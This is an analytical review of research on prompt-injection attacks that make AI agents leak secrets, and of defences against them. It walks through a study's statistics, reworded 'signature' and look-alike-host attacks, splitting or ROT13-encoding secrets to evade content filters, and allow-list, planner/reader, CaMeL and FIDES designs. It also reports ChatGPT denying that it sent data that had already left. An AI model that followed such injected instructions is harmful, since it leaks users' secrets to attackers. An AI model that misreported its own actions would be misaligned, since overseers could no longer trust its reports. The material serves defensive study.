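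All four rows show 0% in the column for data that reached the server. The sample size for a barrier should be the number of attempts, because a run without an attempt doesn't test it. Redirect detection was tested by 25 attempts, so up to 13% of attempts might get past it. The keyword filter was tested by seven, which raises the limit to 35%. The entropy check was tested by none, so its 0% is compatible with any leak rate.

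By the same interval, the 20 attempts in 30 with the system prompt correspond to a true rate between 49% and 81%, clearly below the undefended agent's 89% to 100%. Adding the tags lowered the count to 17, with a range of 39% to 73%. That range overlaps the system prompt's so much that the tags may have had no effect.

The Wilson interval covers only random variation among runs of one fixed test. It assumes that the runs are independent and that the true rate stays the same. All 30 runs used one page and so tested a single attack, which means the 11% does not cover an attacker who writes a different page. Conditions can also change. In *The Framing Gap*, an identical set-up with OpenAI's GPT-4o leaked in 51 of 160 runs on one occasion and 64 of 160 on another, a difference of eight percentage points.

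### Attempt rates that should not have moved

The four filters act after the model has issued a request. Until then, the model has read the same page under the same prompt, so leak attempts should be equally common in all four rows, and about as common as with no defence. Instead, the number of runs with an attempt falls from 30 under the allow-list to 25, 7 and 0 under the other three filters.

The drop from 30 to 25 is borderline, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. Chance cannot explain the drops to 7 and 0. Even if the true attempt rate were only 89%, the lowest rate consistent with the undefended runs, 30 runs without an attempt would be almost impossible.

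Silent Egress suggests that the model avoids random-looking strings while the entropy check is active. The model would have to know about the check to do that, and the paper's description of it mentions only a rule on outgoing addresses. For the keyword filter, the paper suggests that the model sometimes encoded the secret, so the filter found nothing to match. But the filter would then have let the request through. If the model had encoded the secret in the other 23 runs, 23 requests would have reached the collection server, and the paper reports that none did.

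The entropy row is even stranger because the check would have missed the study's example of a fake key, SECRET_API_KEY_12345, if the agent held that key and sent it unchanged. Entropy here measures how varied a string's characters are, in bits per character, and the check blocked values of more than ten characters that scored above 4.0. A string of 20 different characters scores log2(20), or about 4.3. The fake key also has 20 characters, but E and the underscore each occur three times, which lowers its score to 3.85.

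At least three mistakes could have produced such figures.

For the content filters, the attempt column may show how often the filter fired, but this reading fails on the last row, where every defence was on and the allow-list should have fired whenever the model tried to leak. On this reading, the keyword filter fired in seven runs and the entropy check in none, which agrees with the calculation above. The zeros in the last column would have to come from multiplying the other columns without checking the server's log, and the true leak rates would be about 77% for the keyword filter and 100% for the entropy check.

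A fault in the entropy check's code may have ended the runs or skipped the counter before any attempt was recorded. The check was active in both rows with no attempts, so such a fault would explain both and make those 60 runs impossible to evaluate. It would not explain the keyword filter's result.

Alternatively, the test program may have revealed the filters to the model. This could explain every row, but it is hard to believe because the model broke an explicit ban on following web content in 20 of 30 runs, and it would have had to respect an entropy threshold in all 30.

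Accidents of this last kind happen. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, studied agents that store a hostile instruction in memory in one session and act on it in a later one. One of the defences cleaned each memory before the model saw it. Leong found that turning on this defence had also increased the number of tools listed for the model from ten to eleven. No model called the extra tool, but removing an unused tool had changed models' choices elsewhere in the same research.

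Leong credits a defence with an effect only if the undefended agent leaks again when the experiment is repeated, and the defended and undefended agents behave alike until the defence first acts. One model's leak rate fell from 100% to 0% with the memory filter on, but Leong did not credit the filter because the model's behaviour had already changed in the first session, before the filter had anything to act on. In the eBay experiment, the allow-list meets both conditions, but the keyword filter and the entropy check do not.

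Leong's data also show that zero leaks is weak evidence of safety when a model rarely attempts to send anything. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 each leaked in none of 40 runs, which puts the upper limit on each model's leak rate at 8.8%. But the task was to draft an email, and the three models sent only one email in all 120 runs. When Leong supplied the content and asked the models to send it, they copied the attacker on the email in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs respectively.

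The eBay team could settle the question without running the model again if it kept the addresses the agent requested in the 30 undefended runs. The filters are fixed rules, so anyone could run those addresses through each filter and count how many it stops. This would test the filters on real attempts. ceLLMate's scripts similarly tested a browser sandbox without a model.

The rows for the prompts do not have this problem. Those tests had no filter between the model and the server, so the attempts and the arrivals should be equal, and they are. The 480 runs of the main experiment are also sound on this point, as the 16 separate results add up to the reported 423. Redirect detection stopped every attempt it checked, but possibly for a trivial reason. The study's example address has "collect" in its path, which is one of the words the rule looks for, and an attacker can name the path anything.

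### Splitting a secret over several requests

In half of the main runs, the page told the agent to cut the secret into four pieces and send each in its own request, for the attacker to reassemble. The researchers call this sharded exfiltration. It targets defences that judge requests one at a time, because a four-character piece looks like ordinary technical data.

Splitting made the attack less reliable. With direct delivery, the share of runs in which any request arrived fell by 17 percentage points for instructions in the title or link text, 23 for the body and 37 for the description. The researchers suggest that longer instructions compete with the rest of the page for the model's attention, and that the model has to keep count of the pieces. Titles did at least as well as bodies (52 of 60 runs against 48), which doesn't support the researchers' claim that splitting works best where there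 is plenty of room, as in the body of a page.

The study's most obvious error is in the leak figures for split secrets, where Leak@1 is 26.3% and Leak@3 is 15.8%. Leak@3 cannot be lower than Leak@1, because any run with sensitive data in its first request also has it in its first three. The program may have required all of the first three requests to contain recognisable data, when the definition requires only one. That would lower Leak@3 for split secrets but not for whole secrets, which involve only a single request, and both values for whole secrets are indeed 96.7%.

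Leak@1 is doubtful too. At least one request arrived in 185 runs with a split secret, but the researchers' program found sensitive data in the first request in only 63 of them. By their definition a fragment counts as sensitive data, so a correctly executed split should have counted as a leak on its first request. In the other 122 runs, either the model sent something other than a piece of the secret, or the program did not recognise the piece. If the program missed pieces, the 73% fall in Leak@1 that the study reports as the benefit of splitting would partly measure a weakness in the researchers' detector, which an attacker who knows that the pieces belong together does not share.

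A further measure, the completion rate, would show how often all the pieces arrived, but the results include no value for it. In the worked example, the 20-character key is cut into four pieces of four characters, so the last four characters would be missing even if every piece arrived.

The study's summary states that splitting the secret bypasses simple content inspection. All the defence runs sent the secret whole, so they did not test this, but the inspection rules make it very likely. None of the four pieces in the example contains a word from the keyword list. The entropy check ignores values of ten characters or fewer, and a four-character string cannot score above 2 bits per character anyway. Splitting does not affect the allow-list, because every piece still has to go to an address that isn't on the list. *The Framing Gap* makes the same point and leaves open whether a check on the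 content of each request survives splitting, because its agent could take only one action per run.

To catch a split secret by its content, a monitor has to add up the information revealed across requests. For example, a key of 20 characters drawn at random from a set of 64 contains 120 bits, so each four-character piece reveals 24 bits. A limit of 30 bits per request would never trigger, but a limit of 30 bits per session would trigger at the second piece. The eBay researchers recommend correlating requests in this way and limiting how many requests an agent may make per session.

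*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a monitor called NIMBUS that estimates such a total across a conversation. Ideally it would enforce

I₁ + I₂ + … + I_T ≤ B

where I_t is the information about the secret that the agent's output reveals at turn t, beyond what earlier turns revealed, and B is the permitted budget. Nobody can measure these quantities directly in a real conversation, so NIMBUS uses a trained model to estimate them, and warns, cleans the output or blocks it as the total approaches B. The estimation method yields a lower bound, which means that the true leakage may be larger than the score. The developers therefore do not claim a hard limit. Slow leaks become easier to notice, but an attacker who stays under the estimated total may have taken more than B.

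### An easy target

The researchers describe their set-up as deliberately favourable to the attacker. The secret was already in the model's input, so the agent did not have to find it or open a file. The minimal system prompt spelled out how to call the web-request tool. They tested one model and only ordinary web requests, not other routes such as DNS lookups. However, the hostile pages used fairly plain instructions, without the tricks a determined attacker would try, which favoured the defence.

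The 88% is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to any real product. The same model, qwen2.5:7b, leaked the secret in 10% of runs when *The Framing Gap* tested it on ten plainly worded kinds of attack. In that test, the agent's instructions did forbid sending the secret to untrusted addresses.

The eBay researchers argue that larger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more faithfully and handle tools better. They did not test any commercial models, partly to avoid breaching the providers' terms of service. Leong's results for OpenAI's models show no steady trend. In 10 runs each, GPT-4o leaked 10 times, GPT-5 once, GPT-5.1 10 times and GPT-5.2 five times. A defender can't infer a new model's attempt rate from its size or release date, so the rate has to be measured for each model.

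The allow-list result depends less on the model, because the list would have stopped the same request from any agent, but it depends heavily on the attacker's address. The researchers chose a domain plainly outside the list, and they warn that real attackers can use a compromised legitimate site, an abandoned subdomain or a permitted site that redirects visitors. Claude Cowork's allow-list failed in a related way, because an approved destination accepted uploads to anyone's account. Testing an allow-list against such attacks would require a collection server reachable through one of the four permitted domains, which was not the case in any of the 30 runs.

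## The framing gap: an experiment that attacked its own defences

The eBay researchers tested each filter against one plainly worded page and did not reword it to get past the filters. In *The Framing Gap* (August 2026), Md Habibur Rahman and Jaeho Kim of Gyeongsang National University in South Korea did reword their attacks. They found wordings that made a model reveal a secret it had kept in 200 runs, and then attacked their own defences.

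### The same leak in different words

The agent had to summarise a web page. Its input also contained a fake session token that served as a canary, and a policy that allowed the token to go to only one trusted host. The agent then took a single action, either sending data to a web address or finishing, and could add a message to the user. The sending tool was a mock that recorded the call and never opened a connection, so a leak in this experiment means an attempt to send the token that nothing stopped.

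Every trial paired a clean page with a poisoned one. Rahman and Kim counted a leak only if the agent kept the token private on the clean page and leaked it on the poisoned one, which excludes agents that leak even without an injected instruction. The task didn't require the token, so any call that sent it to another host was plainly wrong.

The experiment began with ten kinds of openly worded attack, such as direct orders, text hidden in the page's code, fake policy notices and urgent messages from an IT auditor. OpenAI's GPT-4o leaked data in none of 200 trials. The smaller GPT-4o mini leaked in 10%, all through one kind of attack, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B leaked in 19.5%.

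The researchers then wrote eight versions of a single attack, seven of which presented the leak as routine and did not ask for a secret. One presented the token as an integrity signature that had to go out with the summary. Another presented it as a configuration value, and two others named a destination that resembled the trusted host. GPT-4o leaked in all 20 trials of both the signature and configuration versions. It leaked in 70% and 40% of trials with the look-alike hosts, 10% with another version, and never with the remaining three, for an average of 40% across all eight.

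Removing the confidentiality policy made little difference. The framed pages got the token in 31.9% of trials with the policy and 38.1% without it, a smaller gap than the one between two runs of an identical set-up. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model treated the instruction as part of the job and never recognised it as disclosure, rather than being persuaded to abandon a refusal.

In a further test, the researchers kept the successful signature page and changed only the field's name and the clause justifying it. The token leaked in all 10 trials when the field was called a signature, in none of 20 when it was named as a credential, and in 10 of 40 when it had a neutral name such as "request ID". GPT-4o's caution seems to have depended more on words like "API key" in the attacker's page than on the policy it had received.

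Five of the six models they tested leaked far more often under the new framing. The leak rate of qwen2.5:7b, the eBay team's model, rose from 10% to 62.5%. The exception was Mistral's 7B model, which already leaked 26% of the time and rose only to 27.5%.

### The attacker-effort curve

A page might succeed because of a lucky phrase, so Rahman and Kim wrote five paraphrases of the signature page and ran each ten times on GPT-4o. The leak rates ranged from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 52%, which is the chance of success for an attacker who picks one wording at random. An attacker who can try several wordings needs only one to work, and the chance of that rises to 82% with two, 96% with three and 100% with four.

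The published mean, spread and curve all fit five wordings that leaked in 0, 0, 6, 10 and 10 of their ten runs. There are ten ways to choose two of the five. One choice takes both useless wordings and always fails. Two choices take a useless wording and the 60% one, and fail 40% of the time. Every other choice includes a wording that always works, so

P(failure with two wordings) = (1 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 10 = 0.18

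An attacker who tries three different wordings, chosen at random, has a one in ten chance of picking none that always works. An attack with those three fails 40% of the time, so the attacker fails 4% of the time overall. Most of the gain comes from varying the wording, because on the same figures an attacker who sent one randomly chosen wording three times would succeed only 59% of the time.

This undermines any benchmark that tests each kind of attack with one fixed wording. Such a benchmark would have scored GPT-4o at 0%, 60% or 100% against the signature attack, depending on which of the five pages it used. Running the same page more times would not have fixed this. To measure what an attacker can do, a tester has to vary the wording and report the attacker's best result for a given number of tries. Rahman and Kim give the same warning about their own averages.

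The 96% is the more alarming of two results. The researchers also paraphrased the configuration page five times, and the leak rates ranged from 0% to 70%, with a mean of 14%. Those figures are possible only if one wording caused a leak in seven of ten runs and the other four never did. An attacker who picked three of the five wordings at random and tried each once would then succeed 42% of the time.

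Both curves also start from a page that already worked. When Rahman and Kim wrote 13 new framings, none leaked in 130 trials, although they had predicted that some would. They put the upper limit on the leak rate at 2.9%, but the trials covered only 13 framings. The same formula gives an upper limit of 23% for the share of new framings that would work. Finding the first working page is the hard part, and anyone who gets hold of it can reuse it with little effort. A working page may also be useful against other models. In a public competition with 271,000 attempts against 13 models, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found that attacks that had beaten the most robust models also worked on others 44% to 81% of the time.

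Other studies differ on how much wording matters. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) calculated a similar curve from tests on a very small open model. Even with a warning in the prompt, an attacker would succeed about 45% of the time with one attempt, 83% with three and 99.5% with ten. The warning lowered the ten-attempt figure by 0.3 percentage points.

*GitInject* (2026) got a different result when it attacked an automated coding pipeline running Claude Sonnet 4.5. It tested ten paraphrases of each of two attacks. All of them worked when placed in the project's configuration file, and all failed when placed in the text of a proposed code change. Each paraphrase ran only once, but in that pipeline, where the instruction was placed clearly mattered more than how it was phrased.

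GPT-4o is also an old model. It came out in May 2024 and left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though developers can still use it through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Current models differ widely in how well they resist attacks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that in Gray Swan's tests, the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeded was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The 100% rates on GPT-4o therefore can't be used to estimate the rates for the best models of late 2026.

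Attacks that avoid giving orders still have an advantage. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that tamper with the user's task instead of replacing it. Against a defence that detects and deletes injected text, attacks with an overt new goal succeeded 2.4% of the time, averaged over five models, compared with 12.1% for attacks that falsified the agent's record of its progress on the task.

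### Defences that have to recognise the attack

Rahman and Kim tried several ways to close the gap. The defences that worked differed from those that failed in what they had to recognise.

The easiest defence to apply was a better policy. When the researchers told GPT-4o not to sign, encode, log, append or transmit the token "in any form", the leak rate fell from 31.9% to 0 in 120 trials. When they removed "in any form" but kept the list of forbidden actions, it rose to 48.8%. A defence that fails when three words are removed is hard to rely on, and the model still has to recognise that the attacker's next phrasing falls under the rule.

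A separate model did better as a judge. GPT-4o mini, asked only whether a page contained an instruction to disclose, sign, encode or send a secret, flagged all 80 framed pages and none of the clean ones. Rahman and Kim point out that this is an upper limit, because the judge's prompt described the attack it was looking for. They did not try to hide the injection from the judge. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, describe how other researchers attacked twelve published defences of this general kind. Most of the defences had been reported to allow almost no successful attacks, but attackers who adapted to them succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

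The experiment also included *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), a defence that trains the model itself. The model receives the user's instruction and the outside data in separately marked parts of its input. Its training examples contain an injection and two answers, one that does what the user asked and one that obeys the injection. Earlier training methods only made the first answer more likely, but SecAlign also makes the second less likely. Chen and colleagues measured 0% success for hand-written injections and mostly under 10% for injections that a program had optimised against the model.

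Rahman and Kim used a SecAlign version of Llama 3.1 8B as the agent and put the web page in the part of the prompt reserved for data. With the framed pages, the agent still leaked the token in 32.5% of trials. To check that they had set up the defence properly, they tried the kind of attack it was trained against, a plain order to ignore previous instructions and print a certain word. The ordinary model obeyed 20 times out of 20, and the SecAlign model never did.

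SecAlign worked on the problem it was designed for but not on this one. One likely reason is that its training examples contain a second task that competes with the user's, while the framed page keeps the user's task and adds a detail to it. Chen and colleagues had also trained it to answer questions about text, not to call tools, and Rahman and Kim acknowledge that they used it outside its intended setting.

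They call SecAlign the strongest published defence available, which is doubtful. They did not test its successor, *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter model that cut attack success on AgentDojo from 14.7% to 1.9%. Meta-SecAlign might have done better on the framed pages, but Narisetty and colleagues report that adaptive attackers later broke it 96% of the time. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) had already described attacks that use knowledge of the model's internals against this family of defences.

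Attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time when the page was marked as data but the model had no special training, compared with 21.2% when there was no separation. Rahman and Kim attribute the higher rate to noise because, they say, identical runs had differed by about 13 points, but those runs actually differed by eight. Separation may have made the model easier to fool, though each figure comes from one run over the same few wordings.

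### Guards that have to recognise the secret

A check on the outgoing call doesn't have to judge the attacker's wording. The simplest such check, content inspection, looks for the token in the data and refuses to send the token anywhere but the trusted host. Rahman and Kim attacked it by having the page ask for the token reversed, encoded in Base64 or hexadecimal, or with hyphens or spaces between the characters.

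GPT-4o leaked the token in 56.7% of 120 trials without the guard and in 50.0% with it. The guard stopped all eight leaks of the plain token but none of the 60 leaks of a disguised one, so it blocked about 12% of the leaks. The leak rate for each of the five disguised forms was the same with and without the guard, which suggests that the researchers scored the same recorded calls twice.

They then improved the guard so that it stripped separators, undid the reversal, and decoded Base64 and hexadecimal before looking for the token. It blocked all 120 trials, but this was almost certain because they had built it to undo the disguises on the list. A more informative test used three encodings they had not prepared for. One was ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet and turns SECRET into FRPERG. All 20 ROT13 trials got past the improved guard.

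The other two encodings produced no leaks, which brings the average for the new set to 33.3%, but the guard was not the reason. GPT-4o could not write base32 correctly in any of ten direct requests. It could write the other encoding, a simple alphabet shift, but didn't follow the page's instruction to use it. More capable models can presumably manage more encodings, and an agent that can run code can encrypt the secret with a key from the attacker's page. A guard would therefore have to anticipate more disguises as models improve.

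Content filters in general share this limit. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) points out that a scanner looking for known secrets will pass a message that encodes a key in the spaces between its words. Developers can at least test such filters fairly. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, the researchers kept a set of disguises, including ROT13, look-alike letters and paraphrase, out of one detector's training and used them only to test it.

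### Zeros that follow from a definition

Two of the defences don't check what the outgoing data contains. One was a destination allow-list with a single host, and the other was a planner/reader split, a form of capability isolation. Both reached 0% against every attack, but Rahman and Kim warn that much of this is not a finding.

Their definition of a leak explains why. A call is a leak when the secret can be recovered from the outgoing data and the host is not the trusted one. A leak remains if the defence does not block it.

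| Defence | Blocks a call when | Leaks that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple guard | H is true and the data contains the secret as written | Any disguised secret |
| Decoding guard | H is true and the data contains the secret after known decodings | Secrets in an unknown disguise, such as ROT13 |
| Allow-list | H is true | None, because every leak requires H |

The allow-list blocks every call that could meet the definition of a leak, so the success rate of attacks against it must be zero unless the code is wrong. The same is true of the simple guard as long as the secret is sent undisguised. Rahman and Kim say so about their results table for that guard, which lists 0% for six models under two families of attack. They measured only four of the twelve zeros, in 720 new trials, and derived the other eight from the definition.

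Such a zero is still useful because it does not depend on the attacker's wording or the choice of model, which made every other figure in the experiment unstable. It holds however many wordings the attacker tries, and even if the owner switches to a model that is easier to fool. The policy with the phrase "in any form" also had a zero, 0 of 120, but that only shows what GPT-4o did with particular pages, and the true rate for those pages could still be about 3%. *AgentSecBench* (2026) reports how often attacks succeed separately from "closure", which is whether the defence removed the channel through which the model could have seen the target. A defensive instruction in the prompt always scores zero on closure, however well the model follows it.

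*CapLite* (2026) describes a defence in which ordinary code makes every security decision and two properties hold by construction. As those properties imply, no attack succeeded in 13,935 attacked episodes with 15 open models. Because the design guarantees this result, the tests are mainly evidence that the program works as described, and the enforcement can only be as sound as the policy behind it.

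Persuasion doesn't work on an allow-list enforced in code, but the code can still contain a mistake. Claude Code once checked whether a site was trusted by looking at how its address began, so it would have accepted an attacker's site whose name started with a trusted one, such as modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com. NVD's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that requests to such a site could have gone out without the user's consent until a patch fixed the flaw. Much the same trick worked on GPT-4o when Rahman and Kim gave the attacker's host a trusted-looking name.

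A tester can look for such mistakes by giving the filter look-alike names, oddly written addresses and trusted addresses that redirect elsewhere. The experiment's mock tool never opened a connection, so it could not have shown a redirect.

The definition itself can also be too broad, so a check can run as intended and still allow a leak. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that Claude Code approved every page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where an attacker can publish files and watch the download counts.

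Rahman and Kim did not measure how much legitimate work the allow-list prevents. It blocks every legitimate request to an unlisted site, but their one-step agent had no such requests to make. Their guard raised no false alarms, but this was almost guaranteed because a random-looking canary never appears in ordinary text. A fair test would need a secret that resembles normal language, or one that the agent is allowed to send to one outside company but not another.

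How much legitimate work a defence blocks depends on how precisely its rule fits the danger. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analysed formal models of published attacks and their fixes. Removing every risky tool as soon as an agent read untrusted text stopped the attacks, but it also stopped the agent from paying a legitimate bill. A list of approved payees blocked far fewer legitimate calls.

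Blocking every prompt injection may mean blocking some legitimate actions too. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues informally that attackers can always make a false claim that would justify the action they want if it were true, for example that a message comes from the user. A fixed policy that rejects all such claims will also reject the true ones. An owner can still choose such a policy, and it would block few legitimate actions when it protects a session token with only one legitimate destination.

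### The planner/reader split and its missing slip

The planner/reader split divides the agent into a planner, which chooses the outgoing call and never sees the web page, and a reader, which summarises the page and never holds the token. The attacker's text can therefore distort the summary, but it can't reach the planner, which is the part that could send the token. Rahman and Kim took the idea from CaMeL, a fuller design from 2025, and built only its core.

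On Llama 3.1 8B, the split leaked in none of 100 trials with the openly worded attacks, none of 80 with the framed pages and none of 30 with the new encodings. Like the allow-list's zero, the reader's zero follows from the design, because the reader cannot leak data it never had. A few sentences later, Rahman and Kim write that the informative number is instead a "residual 1/100 planner-side slip". They do not say when the slip happened. If it was in the same 100 trials, either the zero or the 1/100 is wrong.

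The scoring method could reconcile the two versions. A trial counts as a successful attack only if the agent doesn't leak the token on the clean page, so a planner leak there would not raise the attack success rate. The 1 in 100 could also be left over from an earlier run. The two versions are barely distinguishable statistically, since 0 of 100 is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.7% and 1 of 100 with a rate of up to 5.4%.

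An injection can't have caused the slip, because the planner hadn't seen the page. The model would have sent the token somewhere by its own mistake, and it could not have learned the attacker's address from the page. Isolation doesn't protect against that sort of error, because the planner holds both the secret and the sending tool. An allow-list would have stopped the call, which is a good reason to combine it with isolation.

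The split kept 90% of the agent's usefulness, measured by whether the summary named the main people or things on a clean page. That figure comes from nine successes in ten runs, so the true share could be between about 60% and 98%. The test was also easy because the planner could choose its action without knowing what was on the page, which is seldom true of longer tasks.

### Forty-eight trials on ChatGPT

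Rahman and Kim also tried their pages on the ChatGPT product. They gave it a fake secret in conversation, put the pages on the public web and asked for summaries. They ran 20 trials each with the signature page and a look-alike host, and eight more in total with the configuration page and a new page about account recovery. The secret appeared in none of the 48 replies, which puts the true leak rate below 7.4%.

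They decline to say what stopped it. ChatGPT might use a different model, clean the pages it fetches, run a classifier for injections or have stricter instructions. Leaks through the reply might also be the easiest kind to filter. On the account-recovery page, ChatGPT replied that it had found only a placeholder and would not disclose the value. Rahman and Kim take this as a sign of a classifier on the input, but the model could have written the same sentence without one. What ChatGPT reports about its own behaviour is also poor evidence, since Check Point's researchers saw it deny sending data that had already left.

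The paper gives too little weight to the possibility that ChatGPT was running a different model. It attributes the resistance to something "above the base model", which follows only if ChatGPT was running GPT-4o. Rahman and Kim give no date for the test, and after February 2026 ChatGPT would have been running one of GPT-4o's successors.

The two experiments also measured different things. In the laboratory, the framed pages worked by getting the model to make an outgoing call. On the product, the researchers connected no outside accounts and looked for the secret only in the reply. Showing users their own secret does no harm until a link or an image sends it elsewhere. If ChatGPT had tried to put the secret into a web address, OpenAI's check against its public index, which Embrace The Red describes, might have blocked the request without leaving a trace in the reply. The 48 zeros could be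 runs without an attempt, runs with a blocked attempt, or a mixture of both.

### One action per run

The laboratory agent had a single action, which limits what the experiment shows about the defences. An agent in a real product can see that a call failed and try again. On a second try, it could use a different encoding or send the token in pieces to get past the decoding guard. Rahman and Kim say both methods would probably work but are untested.

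The allow-list's guarantee holds for a long task as well as a short one, provided that the trusted host does not pass data on.

The planner/reader split loses more of its protection. In a long task the planner often needs to know what the reader found before it can choose its next step, such as which invoice to pay or whom to answer. Once the reader's findings go back to the planner, anything the attacker put into them can reach the planner too.

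## CaMeL and FIDES: deciding by where data came from

An allow-list works when an agent has one legitimate destination, like the single trusted host in the framing-gap experiment. An email assistant has no such list, because its user may want to write to anyone. A list of known contacts doesn't solve the problem either. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a set of simulated office tasks. In some tasks, the user wants to email lily.white@gmail.com. In others, the user only wants to delete a calendar event, and an injection tells the agent to email that same address with text the attacker chose. Removing the address from the list would block the attack but also break the tasks that need it.

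The two emails differ in how the address got into the call. Provenance tracking records this by labeling each piece of data with where it came from and who may see it. Ordinary code checks the labels before each outgoing call.

### How labels combine

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) defines the two kinds of label used in Microsoft's FIDES. The integrity label marks data as untrusted if an outsider could have written it, and as trusted otherwise. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data.

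When the agent combines data, the labels combine as well. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. The permitted readers are those who may read all of the inputs:

{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dan} = {Ben, Carla}

A summary of two documents with these readers may go only to Ben and Carla.

Language models make this harder because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input shaped the output, so the safe assumption is that all of it did. One untrusted email then makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted, and a strict rule would block every payment and most messages for the rest of the session. CaMeL and FIDES avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. Both build on the "dual LLM" pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023.

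### CaMeL: the program comes first

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL in 2025. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning", and a capability here is a label on a value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes how it works:

1. A planner model receives the user's request and nothing else. It writes a program, in a restricted form of Python, that sets out which tools to call and where the input to each call comes from.
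2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from a piece of text, such as a date in an email, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools, and its answer becomes the value of a variable.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and its permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, a policy (a short Python function) receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies it.

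An injection can still fool the quarantined model, but it can only change the value of a variable and can't add a step to the program. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a program that sends an email to an address taken from an untrusted message. The injected text could not change the subject or the body, and the address kept its untrusted label, so a policy could reject it.

CaMeL needs a planner that knows the steps in advance, as does the simplified planner/reader split in the framing-gap experiment. If a user asks an agent to do whatever is on a to-do list, the planner can't write the program because it hasn't seen the list. CaMeL is also slow, which *ToolFence* (2026) attributes to writing the program, rewriting it after errors and making extra calls to the quarantined model.

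### FIDES: the planner may look, at a price

FIDES keeps the usual loop in which the model picks one action at a time. When a tool returns data that would make the conversation untrusted, FIDES puts the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable, but that makes the whole conversation untrusted and restricts what the agent may do from then on.

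Costa and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the quarantined model may answer only in a fixed form, such as yes or no. If a user wants the agent to create a calendar event only when an email asks for a meeting, the planner needs only a yes or no. An attacker who controls that answer controls a single bit, too little to hold an instruction, so a policy can let the agent act on it.

FIDES checks two main rules before a tool call:

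- Trusted action: the model must have decided on the call in a trusted conversation. In the strict form of the rule, the arguments must be trusted too.
- Permitted flow: everyone who will receive the data must be among its permitted readers.

In the tests, an email could be sent if it met either rule. The user could therefore have a confidential file sent to an outsider by asking for it, but a hijacked agent could email only people already entitled to the data. The permitted-flow rule also rejected any message containing an untrusted link, which blocks attacks like the one on Copilot Cowork, where opening a message sent data to the attacker.

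### A poisoned document, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's proposal and email the summary to a colleague, Dana. The proposal contains a hidden instruction to email the payroll file to a stranger. Only the user and Dana are allowed to read that file.

In CaMeL, the planner writes the whole program before anything opens the proposal. The program reads the proposal, has the quarantined model summarise it, and sends the summary to Dana. The hidden text reaches only the quarantined model, which can at worst return a false summary. No step of the program accesses the payroll file, so the agent never attempts the theft and no check is triggered.

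In FIDES, the same happens if the planner leaves the summary to the quarantined model. If the planner opens the proposal itself, the hidden text may cause it to call the email tool with the payroll file and the stranger's address. That call fails both rules, because the conversation became untrusted when the planner opened the proposal and the stranger is not among the file's readers. FIDES blocks the call and notifies the planner, which can carry on with the summary. The trusted-action rule will fail for the rest of the session, so the summary can now reach Dana only if Dana is allowed to read the proposal.

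A vaguer request is harder to protect. Suppose the user says "send our draft contract to the contact person named in the proposal", and the attacker has put the stranger's address in the proposal. The user did want the contract sent, and the attacker supplied only the address. In FIDES, the planner can pass that address along in a variable without reading it, so the conversation stays trusted. Whether the contract is sent then depends on which form of the trusted-action rule is in force.

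| Check | Strict rule | Rule used in the FIDES tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted action | Fails, because the address came from the proposal | Passes, because it looks only at the conversation and ignores the labels of the arguments |
| Permitted flow | Fails, because the stranger may not read the contract | Fails for the same reason |
| Result | Blocked | Sent, because one rule is enough |

This follows from the published rules, but Costa and colleagues did not report testing such a case. The strict rule would also stop the email if the proposal were genuine and the address belonged to the contact person.

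### How AgentDojo decides that an attack succeeded

Most published scores for these systems come from *AgentDojo*. Its four environments imitate an office suite, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each consists of data objects, such as an inbox and a calendar, that the agent's tools read and change. When the agent sends an email, AgentDojo records it in the simulated mailbox and sends nothing outside the computer.

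Each security test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal from the same environment. In the original version, this gives

40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 tests

for the office, Slack, travel and bank environments in turn. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). After each run, a short function written for that goal inspects the environment and decides whether the attacker got what they wanted, for example whether the agent emailed a security code to the attacker's address. The designers avoided using a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge as well.

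The benchmark reports the share of user tasks completed without an attack, the share completed correctly under attack, and the attack success rate. It doesn't separate blocked attempts from runs without an attempt.

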